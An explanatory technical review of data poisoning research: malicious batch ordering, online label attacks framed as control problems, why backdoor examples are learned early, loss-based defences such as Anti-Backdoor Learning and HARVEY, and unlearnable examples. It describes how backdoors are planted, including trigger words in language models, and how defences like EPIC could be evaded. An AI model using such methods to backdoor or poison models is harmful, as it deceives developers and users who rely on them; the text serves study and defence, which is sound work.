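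If the curvatures vary by a factor of two, σ must be at least 1.8 times μ. Averaging 32 random examples divides σ by about 5.7 and leaves μ unchanged, so whole batches are much less likely to meet the condition.

A single epoch of maliciously ordered data can also set training back. Shumailov and colleagues attacked only epoch 10 of a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10 and left the other epochs in random order. The worst ordering, in which each batch contained images of just one class, reset the network's progress. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss left accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100, when the run ended, so the full duration of the damage is unknown. The lasting damage is also less certain than the immediate damage, because a 3-point gap may be no larger than one standard deviation between runs, which they report as 1–3 points on images.

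A simple convex model would recover quickly. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, returning to random order removes 99% of the average displacement within 44 steps. If a network is still worse after 90 epochs, the bad epoch has probably moved it to a region from which ordinary training reaches a different solution, or reaches the same one much more slowly.

Li and colleagues tested a much smaller intervention, moving between 20 and 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to the front of the training data. They chose digits that would push ReLU units towards zero output. After five epochs, accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points below the clean run's 95.9%. Moving 50 digits did less harm than moving 20, and each setting had only one run, so some of these differences may be chance.

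### Clean batches that imitate poisoned ones

An attacker who controls the batches can also aim for a specific error. Shumailov and colleagues trained networks normally for ten epochs, then used batches of real images whose combined gradient resembled that of a mislabelled image. Changing the network's answer for that image took three to five batches for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, about ten for MobileNet and about 50 for VGG-16. The networks lost at most 10% of their accuracy. The experiment does not show why VGG-16 needed ten or more times as many batches as VGG-11, which is from the same family.

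The same method can create a backdoor. In VGG-16 with batches of 32, a trigger that spanned the whole image succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 56% when the attacker relied on a stand-in model. Ordinary poisoned images succeeded more than 99% of the time. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded 34% and 18% of the time in the same two cases, compared with 11% for a model trained on random batches.

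In theory, clean batches can approximate any gradient if the clean gradients vary in every direction of parameter space. A network with more parameters than training images cannot satisfy this condition, because each image provides at most one independent direction (50,000 images, for example, provide at most 50,000). The attacks rely on rough gradient matches, which may be why their success depends so much on the trigger.

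### Is reordering a form of data poisoning?

Reordering is not poisoning if poisoning means altering the training examples. Li and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can only reorder data from one who adds examples to a set that the learner then shuffles. Shumailov and colleagues use "poisoning" more broadly and describe their method as poisoning with clean data and clean labels. The backdoor experiment supports their usage, since it produces the same kind of misbehaviour as poisoned images.

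However, the two attacks require different access and different defences. An ordering attacker needs control of the software or storage that delivers the data, such as the file system or the random sampler, and cannot succeed just by posting pictures online. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal an ordering attack, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers document where the randomness in their sampling comes from.

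Some of their attacks, including the backdoor, also repeat some examples and leave out others. This changes the weight of each example in the training loss, and therefore where the minimum lies, which makes these attacks closer to poisoning than pure reordering is. The order of poisoned data can matter too, for example whether the poison appears early or late in language-model training.

### A student, a teacher and an attacker

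In online learning, new examples keep arriving, and the model typically trains on each one only once. Without a fixed dataset, training may never reach an end point. The parameters can instead approach a steady state, in which they still fluctuate but the distribution of their values stays the same.

Researchers often study this situation in a teacher–student setting. The teacher is a fixed model that supplies the correct labels, and the student is a model of the same form that learns from them. Researchers know the teacher's parameters, so they can measure exactly how far the student's parameters are from the teacher's.

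Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, add an attacker who wants the student to copy a different model, the target. The student first learns from clean labels. The attacker then replaces each label with a mixture:

(1 − u) × (teacher's label) + u × (target's label)

The label is unchanged at u = 0 and is the target's label at u = 1. The attacker tries to minimise the long-run sum of two penalties, one for the student's squared distance from the target and one, proportional to Cu², for changing the labels. The attack strength is 1/C.

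For linear regression with very large batches, a short calculation gives the steady state. Let d be the student's distance from the teacher, as a fraction of the distance between teacher and target. If u is constant, the mixed labels are exactly those of a linear model that lies a fraction u of the way to the target, so the student converges to d = u. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker's cost per step is then

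(1 − u)² + Cu²

This is smallest at u = 1/(1 + C). Margiotta and colleagues get the same result from the full problem, in which u may vary over time. In their simulations, each step closes about 2% of the remaining gap on average. Under a constant attack, the student would get halfway to its new steady state in about 35 steps and 99% of the way in about 230. It would return to the teacher at the same rate if the attack stopped.

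### Why accuracy can collapse at a threshold

Suppose the student is a classifier that uses only the sign of its output, and the target is the exact opposite of the teacher. The student's weights at distance d are then 1 − 2d times the teacher's, so every output changes from the correct sign to the wrong one when d passes ½. This happens when the attack strength passes 1, and accuracy drops from 100% to 0%.

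| Attack strength (1/C) | Distance d | Student's weights relative to the teacher's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0% |

Margiotta and colleagues call this a phase transition, but only the accuracy jumps. The weights and the squared error change smoothly, so monitoring them would give earlier warning than monitoring accuracy.

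The jump also depends on the choice of target. If the target's weights were perpendicular to the teacher's and of the same length, the student's weights would rotate gradually instead of shrinking and changing sign. For normally distributed inputs, accuracy would fall smoothly from 100% at d = 0 to 75% at d = ½ and 50% at d = 1.

Crossing the threshold is much harder for an attacker who controls only a share ε of the labels. In large batches the steady state is then d = εu, because the clean labels still pull the student towards the teacher. For an attacker who does not take these clean labels into account, Margiotta and colleagues find

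d = 1/(1 + C/ε)

At ε = 10%, the attack strength must exceed 10 to flip the predictions, and u must exceed 5, so the altered labels lie far beyond the target's. If u cannot exceed 1, the attacker needs more than half of the labels.

### Online poisoning as a control problem

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the poisoning of a data stream as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a sequence of actions to optimise a long-run objective. Earlier attacks on data streams had assumed a clairvoyant attacker, who knows every future example. The attacker in this paper knows how the model updates itself and which examples have already arrived, and uses those examples to estimate what will come next.

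They prove that the extra cost of using an estimated distribution is at most proportional to the error in the estimate. If the stream draws from a fixed, finite dataset, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. However, the bound is loose. With the discounting used in their experiments, which weights each step 1% less than the one before, it is informative only when the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of less than about 0.01.

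In one test, a model tracked the centres of two clusters, at −1 and 1, while an attacker tried to move the model's estimates to −3 and 3. The attacker's total score after 500 steps, where lower is better, was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 when the attacker knew the future data. An attacker that planned 100 steps ahead without this knowledge scored 1,265. It made large changes early on, then small ones to hold the estimates in place.

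A greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step, scored 3,372, little better than no attack. Each step moved an estimate by at most 1% of its distance to the new example, so the immediate benefit of a large change rarely outweighed its cost. The greedy attacker also did poorly in ten tests on real datasets. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead, but planning took up to 24 hours for 300 steps.

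Margiotta and colleagues, by contrast, found that a greedy attacker could be almost as effective as a clairvoyant one. Their greedy attacker multiplies the benefit at the next step by the number of steps over which the student typically retains a change, which is about 50 in their linear simulations. This weighting lets the attacker take the future into account without predicting it, and with far less computation than a planner needs. It is also the main reason the two findings differ.

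### Small batches help the attacker

For normally distributed inputs and batches of size B, the greedy attack moves the average weights of a linear student to

d = 1/(1 + C × B/(B + 2))

At C = 1, this distance is 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. The average label change falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and then 0.25. With small batches, the attacker therefore gets a larger effect from smaller changes.

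A student with one input shows why, because an example's influence on the student and the greedy attacker's choice of u are both proportional to x². Their combined effect is proportional to x⁴, which averages 3 for a standard normal input. If u were the same for all examples, the effect would be proportional to x², which averages 1. Choosing u separately for each example therefore has the same effect on d as dividing C by three.

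The attacker cannot exploit these differences in a large batch if u is the same for all the labels. Setting u separately for each example lets the attacker exploit them and reach d = 1/(1 + C/3) at any batch size. Larger batches therefore protect the student only if the attacker has to use the same u for every label in a batch.

Small batches also make the student's weights fluctuate more. Near the threshold, the student is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, so its average accuracy falls gradually as the attack gets stronger. The fall is steeper with larger batches.

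### Tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues tested the greedy attack on two binary classification tasks. They trained logistic regression and a small convolutional network, LeNet, to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. To distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, they used VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks pretrained on a larger image collection, and trained only the last layer during the attack. A teacher network of the same type supplied the clean labels. Most results are averages over ten streams of 100,000 batches, but they ran LeNet only once per setting.

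All four models moved further from the teacher as the attack grew stronger, and their accuracy collapsed beyond a critical strength. For logistic regression, this happened near strength 1, as the linear theory predicts. Smaller batches again made the attacks more effective. The cat and dog models used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so they did not exactly match the teacher when there was no attack, or the target when the attack was very strong.

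These tests support the theory for label attacks on simple tasks, but the attacker in them sees the student's current weights and can change every label in every batch, and the student has no defence. Margiotta and colleagues also note that attacks slow the learning dynamics of complex networks, so the steady state takes longer to reach and is less relevant to an attacker with little time.

### Limits on attackers who adapt

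Later work uses the control view to protect the learner. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* considers a model that, at each step, receives an example chosen by the attacker with probability ε and a clean example otherwise. The attacker can react to everything that has happened so far.

Let V be any function of the parameters. In a steady state, the average of V is the same from one step to the next. Adding the expected change in V to the loss therefore leaves the long-run average loss unchanged, and an average cannot exceed the largest possible value:

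long-run average loss ≤ maximum of (loss at θ + expected change in V at the next step)

The maximum covers all parameter values and all permitted poison. The bound is valid for every choice of V and tight when V is chosen well.

Suppose a model estimates a mean whose true value is 0, using the update θ ← θ + η(z − θ) for each new value z. The poisoned values must lie between −R and R, and the loss is θ². With V = θ²/η and a very small η, the expression inside the maximum is about

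−θ² + 2εzθ

The squared error cannot exceed (εR)². An attacker who submits R every time moves the average estimate to εR, so an attacker gains almost nothing by reacting to the model in this problem. At ε = 1% and R = 10, the error is about 0.1 whether or not the attacker reacts.

The paper calculates bounds of this kind for mean estimation and linear classifiers. It tests the classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with poison rates from 1% to 5%. The losses under the attacks tested stay below the bounds. The paper also applies the method to a linear model that predicts human ratings of chatbot answers, and finds that a poor choice of learning rate and regularisation can leave the model much more vulnerable. The method does not yet cover deep networks.

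A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), lists poisoning spread over many rounds of learning as a subject for future research. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a related case, where a model learns one task after another. It treats the problem as a game between learner and attacker. The attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks, and the average squared size of the changes to each is also limited. The attacker can shift the data in a consistent direction or make them more variable. An attacker who adds variability does best to concentrate it in the direction that most affects the fitted parameters. The formula for this direction contains an inverse of the curvature, as the quadratic law does, so nearly flat directions of the loss are again especially vulnerable.

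## Why backdoor examples are often learned first

A network learns some training examples much sooner than others, even when they arrive in random order. In many backdoor attacks, the poisoned examples are among the first it learns, and several defences use this to find them.

### Loss curves under nine attacks

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They used SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.1, without the usual data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping images during training). For each of nine attacks, they plotted the average training loss separately for clean and poisoned examples.

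In all nine cases, the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss during the first few epochs. In six of them, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid pattern | 100% | Almost zero |
| Trojan | Watermark | 100% | Almost zero |
| Blend | Random pixels mixed into the whole picture | 100% | Almost zero |
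| Dynamic | Pattern that varies from picture to picture | 100% | Almost zero |
| CL | Grid pattern and faint noise, labels unchanged | 99.8% | Almost zero |
| DFST | Change in the picture's style | 99.8% | Almost zero |
| SIG | Sine wave across the picture, labels unchanged | 99.5% | Higher |
| LBA | Pattern found by optimisation | 99.1% | Higher |
| FC | Changes found by optimisation | 88.5% | Higher |

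Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three slower attacks have the lowest success rates, but eight of the nine rates are between 99% and 100%, so the conclusion depends mainly on the exception, FC. Varying the poison rate of a single attack is a cleaner test. With BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher rates.

Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, found the same pattern in training accuracy. Early in training, the network classified poisoned pictures more accurately than clean ones. They tested the BadNets and SIG attacks on the same network and dataset, at the same poison rate.

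### When the poisoned loss falls more slowly

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They tested BadNets, Blend and SIG. For Blend, they varied both the poison rate and the trigger strength, which is the trigger image's share of the blended picture. At 0.2, each pixel is 80% original picture and 20% trigger.

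In most runs, the poisoned loss again fell faster than the clean loss, and the gap grew with both the poison rate and the trigger strength. The exception was BadNets, whose poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss in some runs, although the trigger still had a high success rate on the finished network.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the BadNets patch is too small to survive data augmentation. As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the trigger is a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of a 32 × 32 image. A common form of augmentation adds a 4-pixel border on every side and then cuts out a random 32 × 32 square. Only about 31% of these crops contain the whole patch, and about 40% contain none of it.

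A crop without the patch is a mislabelled picture, and a network that has learned the trigger perfectly will still predict its true class. If the network assigns the attacker's label a probability of 1%, the loss on that crop is 4.6. The average poisoned loss over all crops would then be about 1.8, even if the network responded correctly whenever any part of the patch was visible. A slow fall in the poisoned loss therefore does not necessarily mean that the network is slow to learn the trigger.

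The earlier experiment did not use augmentation, which would explain why its model learned the BadNets backdoor so quickly. But the two experiments also used different networks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

The benchmark also tracked forgetting, which happens when a network classifies a training example according to its label in one epoch but not in the next. Under the Blend attack, the network forgot poisoned pictures less often as the poison rate and trigger strength rose. It forgot them less often than clean pictures only when both were high enough. With weak or rare triggers, poisoned examples are therefore less stable once learned, as well as slower to learn, and their ranking by loss may depend on the epoch.

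### Gradients that point the same way

To explain the difference in speed, Wu and colleagues measured the gradients of clean and poisoned examples under the Blend attack. One measure is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which for a single parameter is the square of the gradient's mean over a set of examples, divided by its variance. If 60% of the examples have a gradient of 1 and 40% have −1, the ratio is about 0.04. If the split is 95% to 5%, it is about 4.3. The ratio measures how closely the gradients agree, regardless of their size, because multiplying every gradient by ten leaves it unchanged.

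The ratio, averaged over all parameters, was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poison rate and trigger strength tested, especially in early epochs. The poisoned gradients were also much longer. At a poison rate of 0.1%, they were still long and consistent, but they contributed little to the average gradient because only about 50 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned.

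There are two possible reasons why the poisoned gradients agree in these measurements. Li and colleagues, like Ying and Wu, emphasise that a trigger is a simple feature. The network needs only to connect one pattern to one class, whereas it must learn many features to recognise a dog or a lorry. Wu and colleagues also describe the trigger as a simple mapping, but they attribute the high signal-to-noise ratio to the shared target label. All the poisoned examples push the network towards the same class, while the clean ones push it towards ten different classes.

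In a linear classifier, both effects appear in one formula. Let x be an example's input and e its error, which lists the predicted probability of each class minus the correct value (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). The dot product of the gradients of two examples is

(e₁ · e₂) × (x₁ · x₂)

Suppose there are ten classes and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.1. The error product e₁ · e₂ is then 0.9 for two examples with the same label and −0.1 for two with different labels. It averages zero over pairs of clean examples if the classes are equally common, but is always 0.9 for pairs of poisoned examples that share a target label.

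The input product x₁ · x₂ depends on what the two pictures share. If unrelated pictures have an input product of zero on average, adding the same trigger to both makes the average positive. Poisoned gradients then agree because the examples share both a label and a trigger. If unrelated pictures shared only the wrong label, or shared the trigger but had random labels, their gradients would agree no more than chance. The difference is less clear-cut for real pictures, which share some brightness and colour. The same formula holds for the last layer of a deep network if x stands for the features that reach that layer.

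Two results support the idea that backdoor examples are learned early because the trigger is a simple feature. In the benchmark, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster when the trigger was stronger, even though the poison rate and target label stayed the same. *Setting the Trap* (2023) froze the language model RoBERTa and trained small classifiers on the features from each of its layers, using sentences labelled by sentiment. The lower layers, which mainly capture surface features such as phrases and syntax, were enough to learn a trigger word but not to judge sentiment well. The labels were the same for every layer, so they cannot explain why the lower layers were better suited to the trigger.

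The evidence for the shared label's effect is less direct. The clean group in the gradient measurements contained all ten classes, so the clean and poisoned groups differed in their labels as well as in the presence of a trigger. Comparing poisoned pictures with clean pictures from the target class would remove the difference in labels.

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks without augmentation and plotted the last hidden layer's features in two dimensions at several stages of training. Under BadNets and Blend, the poisoned pictures soon formed a cluster separate from the clean pictures with the same label. Under WaNet, which warps each picture slightly, the poisoned pictures were mixed with the clean ones early on and separated only later. In a clean-label attack, they first scattered among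 the clean clusters and later merged into the target class.

The shared label cannot explain the early separation under BadNets and Blend, because both groups had that label. The shared label also did not produce an early separation under WaNet. These maps show how the network arranges pictures, not how fast it learns them, but they suggest that a conspicuous trigger matters more than a shared label.

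Liu and colleagues also estimated how much information the hidden layer kept about each input. For Blend, the estimate fell almost to zero by the end of training, so the network had discarded nearly everything in the poisoned pictures except the trigger. For BadNets at a 10% poison rate, the estimate stayed higher than for clean pictures. The network seems to have learned the patch first and then also encoded the objects around it. A quickly learned trigger does not always stop a network from learning the rest of the picture.

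### Targeted poisons without a trigger

Some targeted attacks use no trigger and aim to change the network's prediction for one particular picture. The poisoned training pictures keep their correct labels and contain only faint changes. The attacker chooses these changes so that the pictures' average gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient the target picture would have with the attacker's label. If this holds throughout training, each step that fits the poisoned pictures also moves the prediction for the target towards the wrong class.

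In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied which of these pictures are responsible for the attack. They took 500 CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned with the Gradient Matching attack and tried different combinations to find the smallest set that still worked. When the network trained from scratch, only about 40 of them (8%) were needed. In transfer learning, where only the last layer is trainable, about 90% were needed. This is probably because the gradient of one layer has fewer dimensions than that of a whole network, so a faint change to a picture can match it much more easily.

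At different points in training, the effective poisons lay within their own class, within the target's class or on the boundary between classes. They were not the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence. When Yang and colleagues dropped the highest-loss examples, they lost many clean pictures and still did not eliminate the effective poisons.

After a few epochs, before the network began to misclassify the target, the effective poisons' gradients became more similar to the target's gradient but very different from one another. Yang and colleagues explain that each effective poison starts from a different image, so its gradient takes a different path towards the target's. The ineffective poisons' gradients stayed in larger groups within their own class.

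In high-dimensional spaces, the gradients of poison examples can differ greatly from one another and still combine into a strong push along the target's gradient. Suppose 40 gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and their remaining parts point in unrelated directions. Any two of them then have a cosine of only about 0.09, so each poison can look isolated. Averaging all 40 largely cancels the unrelated parts, and the result has a cosine of about 0.89 with the target's gradient.

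A defence called EPIC looks for this isolation. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, it chooses representative examples from each class so that every other example's gradient is close to that of a representative. It then drops the representatives that have no other examples assigned to them and repeats the process every few epochs. To save time, it compares only the gradients with respect to the last layer's input.

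| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor | From scratch | 79% | 12% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

EPIC also comes with a theorem about the effect of dropping examples. Let ρ be the largest change in the length of the full gradient that this causes, and G the largest gradient length. If half the squared gradient length is always at least μ times the loss, the training loss falls at the usual rate towards a floor of

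(2ρG − ρ²)/(2μ)

With G = 1 and μ = 0.1, a change of ρ = 0.01 gives a floor of about 0.1, and ρ = 0.1 gives a floor of about 0.95. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the dropped examples contribute very little to the gradient. It also compares training with and without the dropped examples, so it does not show that the defence has removed the poison.

Yang and colleagues say an attacker could evade EPIC by making effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, although they expect this to take substantial resources. Ordinary backdoor examples already have similar gradients, so a search for isolated gradients would probably miss many of them. Sorting by loss can find backdoor examples that the network learns early, but it misses the isolated poisons in a targeted attack.

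### Defences that sort examples by early loss

The simplest defence based on early learning is to stop training after a few epochs and remove the examples with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues found that this works poorly. The loss curves show averages, so some poisoned examples may still have a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss. With BadNets at a 10% poison rate, they selected the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, only 26% of the selected examples were poisoned, compared with 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89% on traffic signs. A random selection would be about 10% poisoned.

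The Anti-Backdoor Learning defence widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses before it selects the lowest-loss examples. For the first 20 epochs, it reverses the gradient of any example whose loss is below 0.5, which means the model gives the labelled class a probability above about 61%. This keeps clean losses from falling much further, but poisoned losses fall so quickly that they still end up lowest. With this change, all the selected examples were poisoned on all three datasets.

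When 10% of the data were poisoned, a network retrained from scratch without the selected 1% still had an attack success rate of 100%. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore uses the selected examples to undo the backdoor. It trains on the full dataset for 60 more epochs, then raises the loss on the selected examples for 20 epochs at a very low learning rate. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate from 98% to 8%. So few examples are enough because they all link the same trigger to the same target class.

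The defence can fail completely if the selection is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested it against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 10%, all 500 selected pictures were poisoned, but at 5% none were. This may be partly because each class contains only 10% of the training pictures. If the poison rate refers to the whole dataset, a 10% clean-label attack must put the trigger on every picture in the target class. At 5%, half of the class is clean, so the network can also learn the class from ordinary pictures.

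However, Li and colleagues had reported that their defence worked against a version of the same attack at a poison rate of only 1%, although that version succeeded just 54% of the time even without a defence. The conflicting results show that a loss-based defence depends heavily on details of the attack and the training, not only on the poison rate.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, compared several such defences, mostly at a poison rate of 10%. They found that the losses of clean and poisoned examples overlap after training, so no fixed threshold can separate them exactly. They also developed their own defence, HARVEY. The table gives the attack success rates, including those on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

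| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 100% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.9% | 55.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blend | 99.98% | 99.99% | 0.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WaNet | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning's weak result against WaNet on CIFAR-10 fits the finding that WaNet's poisoned images stay mixed with clean ones early in training. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the defence stopped WaNet and failed against Blend, so the type of trigger alone does not predict where it will fail. It also reduced accuracy more than in the original tests, with average accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet falling from 57% to 47%.

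HARVEY uses early learning in a different way. It deliberately trains a reference network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and the ordinary task as weakly as possible:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and take the half of the examples with the lowest loss. This half contains a higher share of poison than the full dataset.
2. Train a new reference network on these examples, while raising its loss on the examples that seem clean.
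3. Use the reference network to select a smaller and more heavily poisoned set, and repeat.
4. Recover clean examples that the last reference network has wrongly marked as poisoned, discard the rest of the suspicious set and train the final network on what remains.

The method needs only a rough difference in early loss to start, because each round increases the difference. In tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, it kept the attack success rate below 2% with almost no loss of accuracy. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it found 99.7% of the poisoned pictures on average, but about a third of the pictures it discarded were clean. Training took nearly twice as long as normal. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the method works because a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a network that specialises in the backdoor is a more reliable guide than one that specialises in clean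 data.

Researchers have modified loss-based selection in other ways. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists methods that keep adjusting the boundary between clean and poisoned data or gradually remove false alarms, as well as a 2025 method that uses causal modelling to separate triggers from true classes. Some detectors do not use loss. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes one that brightens a picture's pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to for poisoned pictures.

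A more basic difficulty is that the effect of a poisoned example can depend on the clean examples in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models and an image classifier on small sets of poisoned examples. Some models failed to learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples alone, but learned it reliably when the researchers added clean examples with the same task and format.

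A linear model with two inputs can illustrate this. One input is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the other is always 1 and represents the format. In every poisoned example, both inputs and the desired output are 1. On these examples alone, gradient descent raises both weights from 0 to 0.5, so the model outputs 1 with the trigger and 0.5 without it. Adding clean examples, which have the format but no trigger and a desired output of 0, lowers the format weight to 0 and raises the trigger weight to 1, so the unwanted output appears only with the trigger.

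In this model, clean data do not speed up learning at first, but they determine which feature the model eventually associates with the bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset. Loss-based defences partly avoid this problem because they measure each example's loss while the network trains on all the data. A defender who instead tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could find no backdoor, then create one by adding the same batch to clean training data.

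## Unlearnable examples: fast training with poor results

A network that learns a backdoor trigger early usually later learns the ordinary task from the clean examples. But if every training picture contains an easily learned pattern that predicts its label, the network can bring its training loss close to zero by fitting the pattern alone. It then trains quickly but performs poorly on clean pictures.

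Unlearnable examples are pictures altered so that a model trained on them performs poorly. The labels stay correct, and each pixel value changes usually by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people can hardly see the difference. This is an availability attack with a poison rate of 100%, but its usual purpose is to protect data. People could alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting them without permission could not train a useful model on them.

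### Noise that minimises the training loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, make the noise by minimising the same loss that training minimises. If δ is the change to a picture x with label y, the problem is

min over θ, min over δ: average of loss(x + δ, y; θ)

with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255. The method alternates between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower that network's loss further. The noise can differ from picture to picture or be the same for a whole class.

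Unlearnable examples are meant to leave a network nothing to learn by bringing their loss close to zero. In the network's last layer, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by its features. If the probability of the correct class rises from 10% to 99%, the error for that class falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and the gradient shrinks about 90-fold. The same error multiplies every feature, so the gradient for the real features shrinks too, even if the network has barely begun to learn them.

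A model with two parameters shows the effect. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and every label y is 1 or −1. The real feature x₁ equals y. The second feature x₂ is 0 in clean pictures, and the noise changes it to 3y. Starting from zero with η = 0.05, gradient descent halves the training error at every step and brings it below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps. By then θ₁ is only about 0.1, so the model's output on a clean picture is a tenth of the correct value. Its sign is still right, but in a real network other features could easily outweigh such a weak signal. Without the noise, training would take 90 steps to reach the same error and end with θ₁ close to 1.

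Huang and colleagues adjust the noise until the network they use to make it correctly classifies more than 99% of the altered training pictures, or more than 90% for class-wise noise. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. The table lists the stopping thresholds and the accuracy of new 18-layer networks on clean test pictures. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

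| | No noise | Noise for each picture | Noise for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered training pictures, network used to make the noise | – | over 99% | over 90% |
| Clean test pictures, SVHN | 96% | 8% | 9% |
| Clean test pictures, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| Clean test pictures, CIFAR-100 | 71% | 15% | 4% |

### The noise as a shortcut

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, subtracted the original pictures from the altered ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It fitted four of five kinds of noise perfectly and the fifth with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise was therefore almost linearly separable, meaning weighted sums of the pixel values were enough to tell the classes apart. This held even for adversarial noise, which is made by the opposite method, changing pictures to mislead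 an already trained network.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the noise works as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not in clean data. To test this, they generated random noise, without using a network or the pictures, that was linearly separable by class. An 18-layer network trained on pictures with this noise reached 13.5% accuracy on clean data, lower than the 19.9% for error-minimising noise.

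They call linear separability sufficient for the attack, but one of their experiments contradicts this. Noise that varied from pixel to pixel instead of in small blocks was still linearly separable, yet clean accuracy stayed high under random cropping and flipping, so a shortcut must also survive data augmentation.

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation by removing the shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on the altered pictures, then deleted the directions it used from every picture. With class-wise error-minimising noise, this raised a network's clean accuracy from 14% to 90%. The pictures still contained nearly all the information needed to learn the task, so the shortcut must have caused most of the failure.

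The same treatment did nothing against autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule generates each pixel's change from those of its neighbours. A linear classifier fit only 39.6% of this noise, compared with 53.9% of clean images, so the noise is not linearly separable. Networks trained on the altered images still reached only 14% accuracy on clean ones, which shows that a poison can work without linear separability. A small convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be a better criterion.

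Which noise is simple to learn depends on the network. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer fully connected network and an 18-layer convolutional network on the same altered pictures. With adversarial or autoregressive noise, the two-layer network's accuracy was about 56%, the same as after training on clean data, but the 18-layer network's fell from 94% to 11% and 17%, respectively. Adversarial noise is linearly separable on its own, but the two-layer network apparently could not pick it out once it was mixed with a picture.

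Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure, the mutual information between a network's features for the original and altered pictures, which indicates how much one set of features reveals about the other. It was 0.67 for random noise and between 0.50 and 0.64 for nine kinds of unlearnable noise. The drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy across the different kinds of noise. When error-minimising noise was also designed to lower mutual information, clean accuracy fell from 24% to 16%. The measure helps predict damage, but it does not explain why training favours the noise, because low mutual information could be a result of learning the shortcut.

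Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, stay closer to the shortcut explanation. They generated their noise using only a linear classifier, in under a minute on one graphics processor. The noise cut an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 13%. Deep networks trained on this and earlier kinds of unlearnable data behaved more like linear models, which may limit what they can learn about the images.

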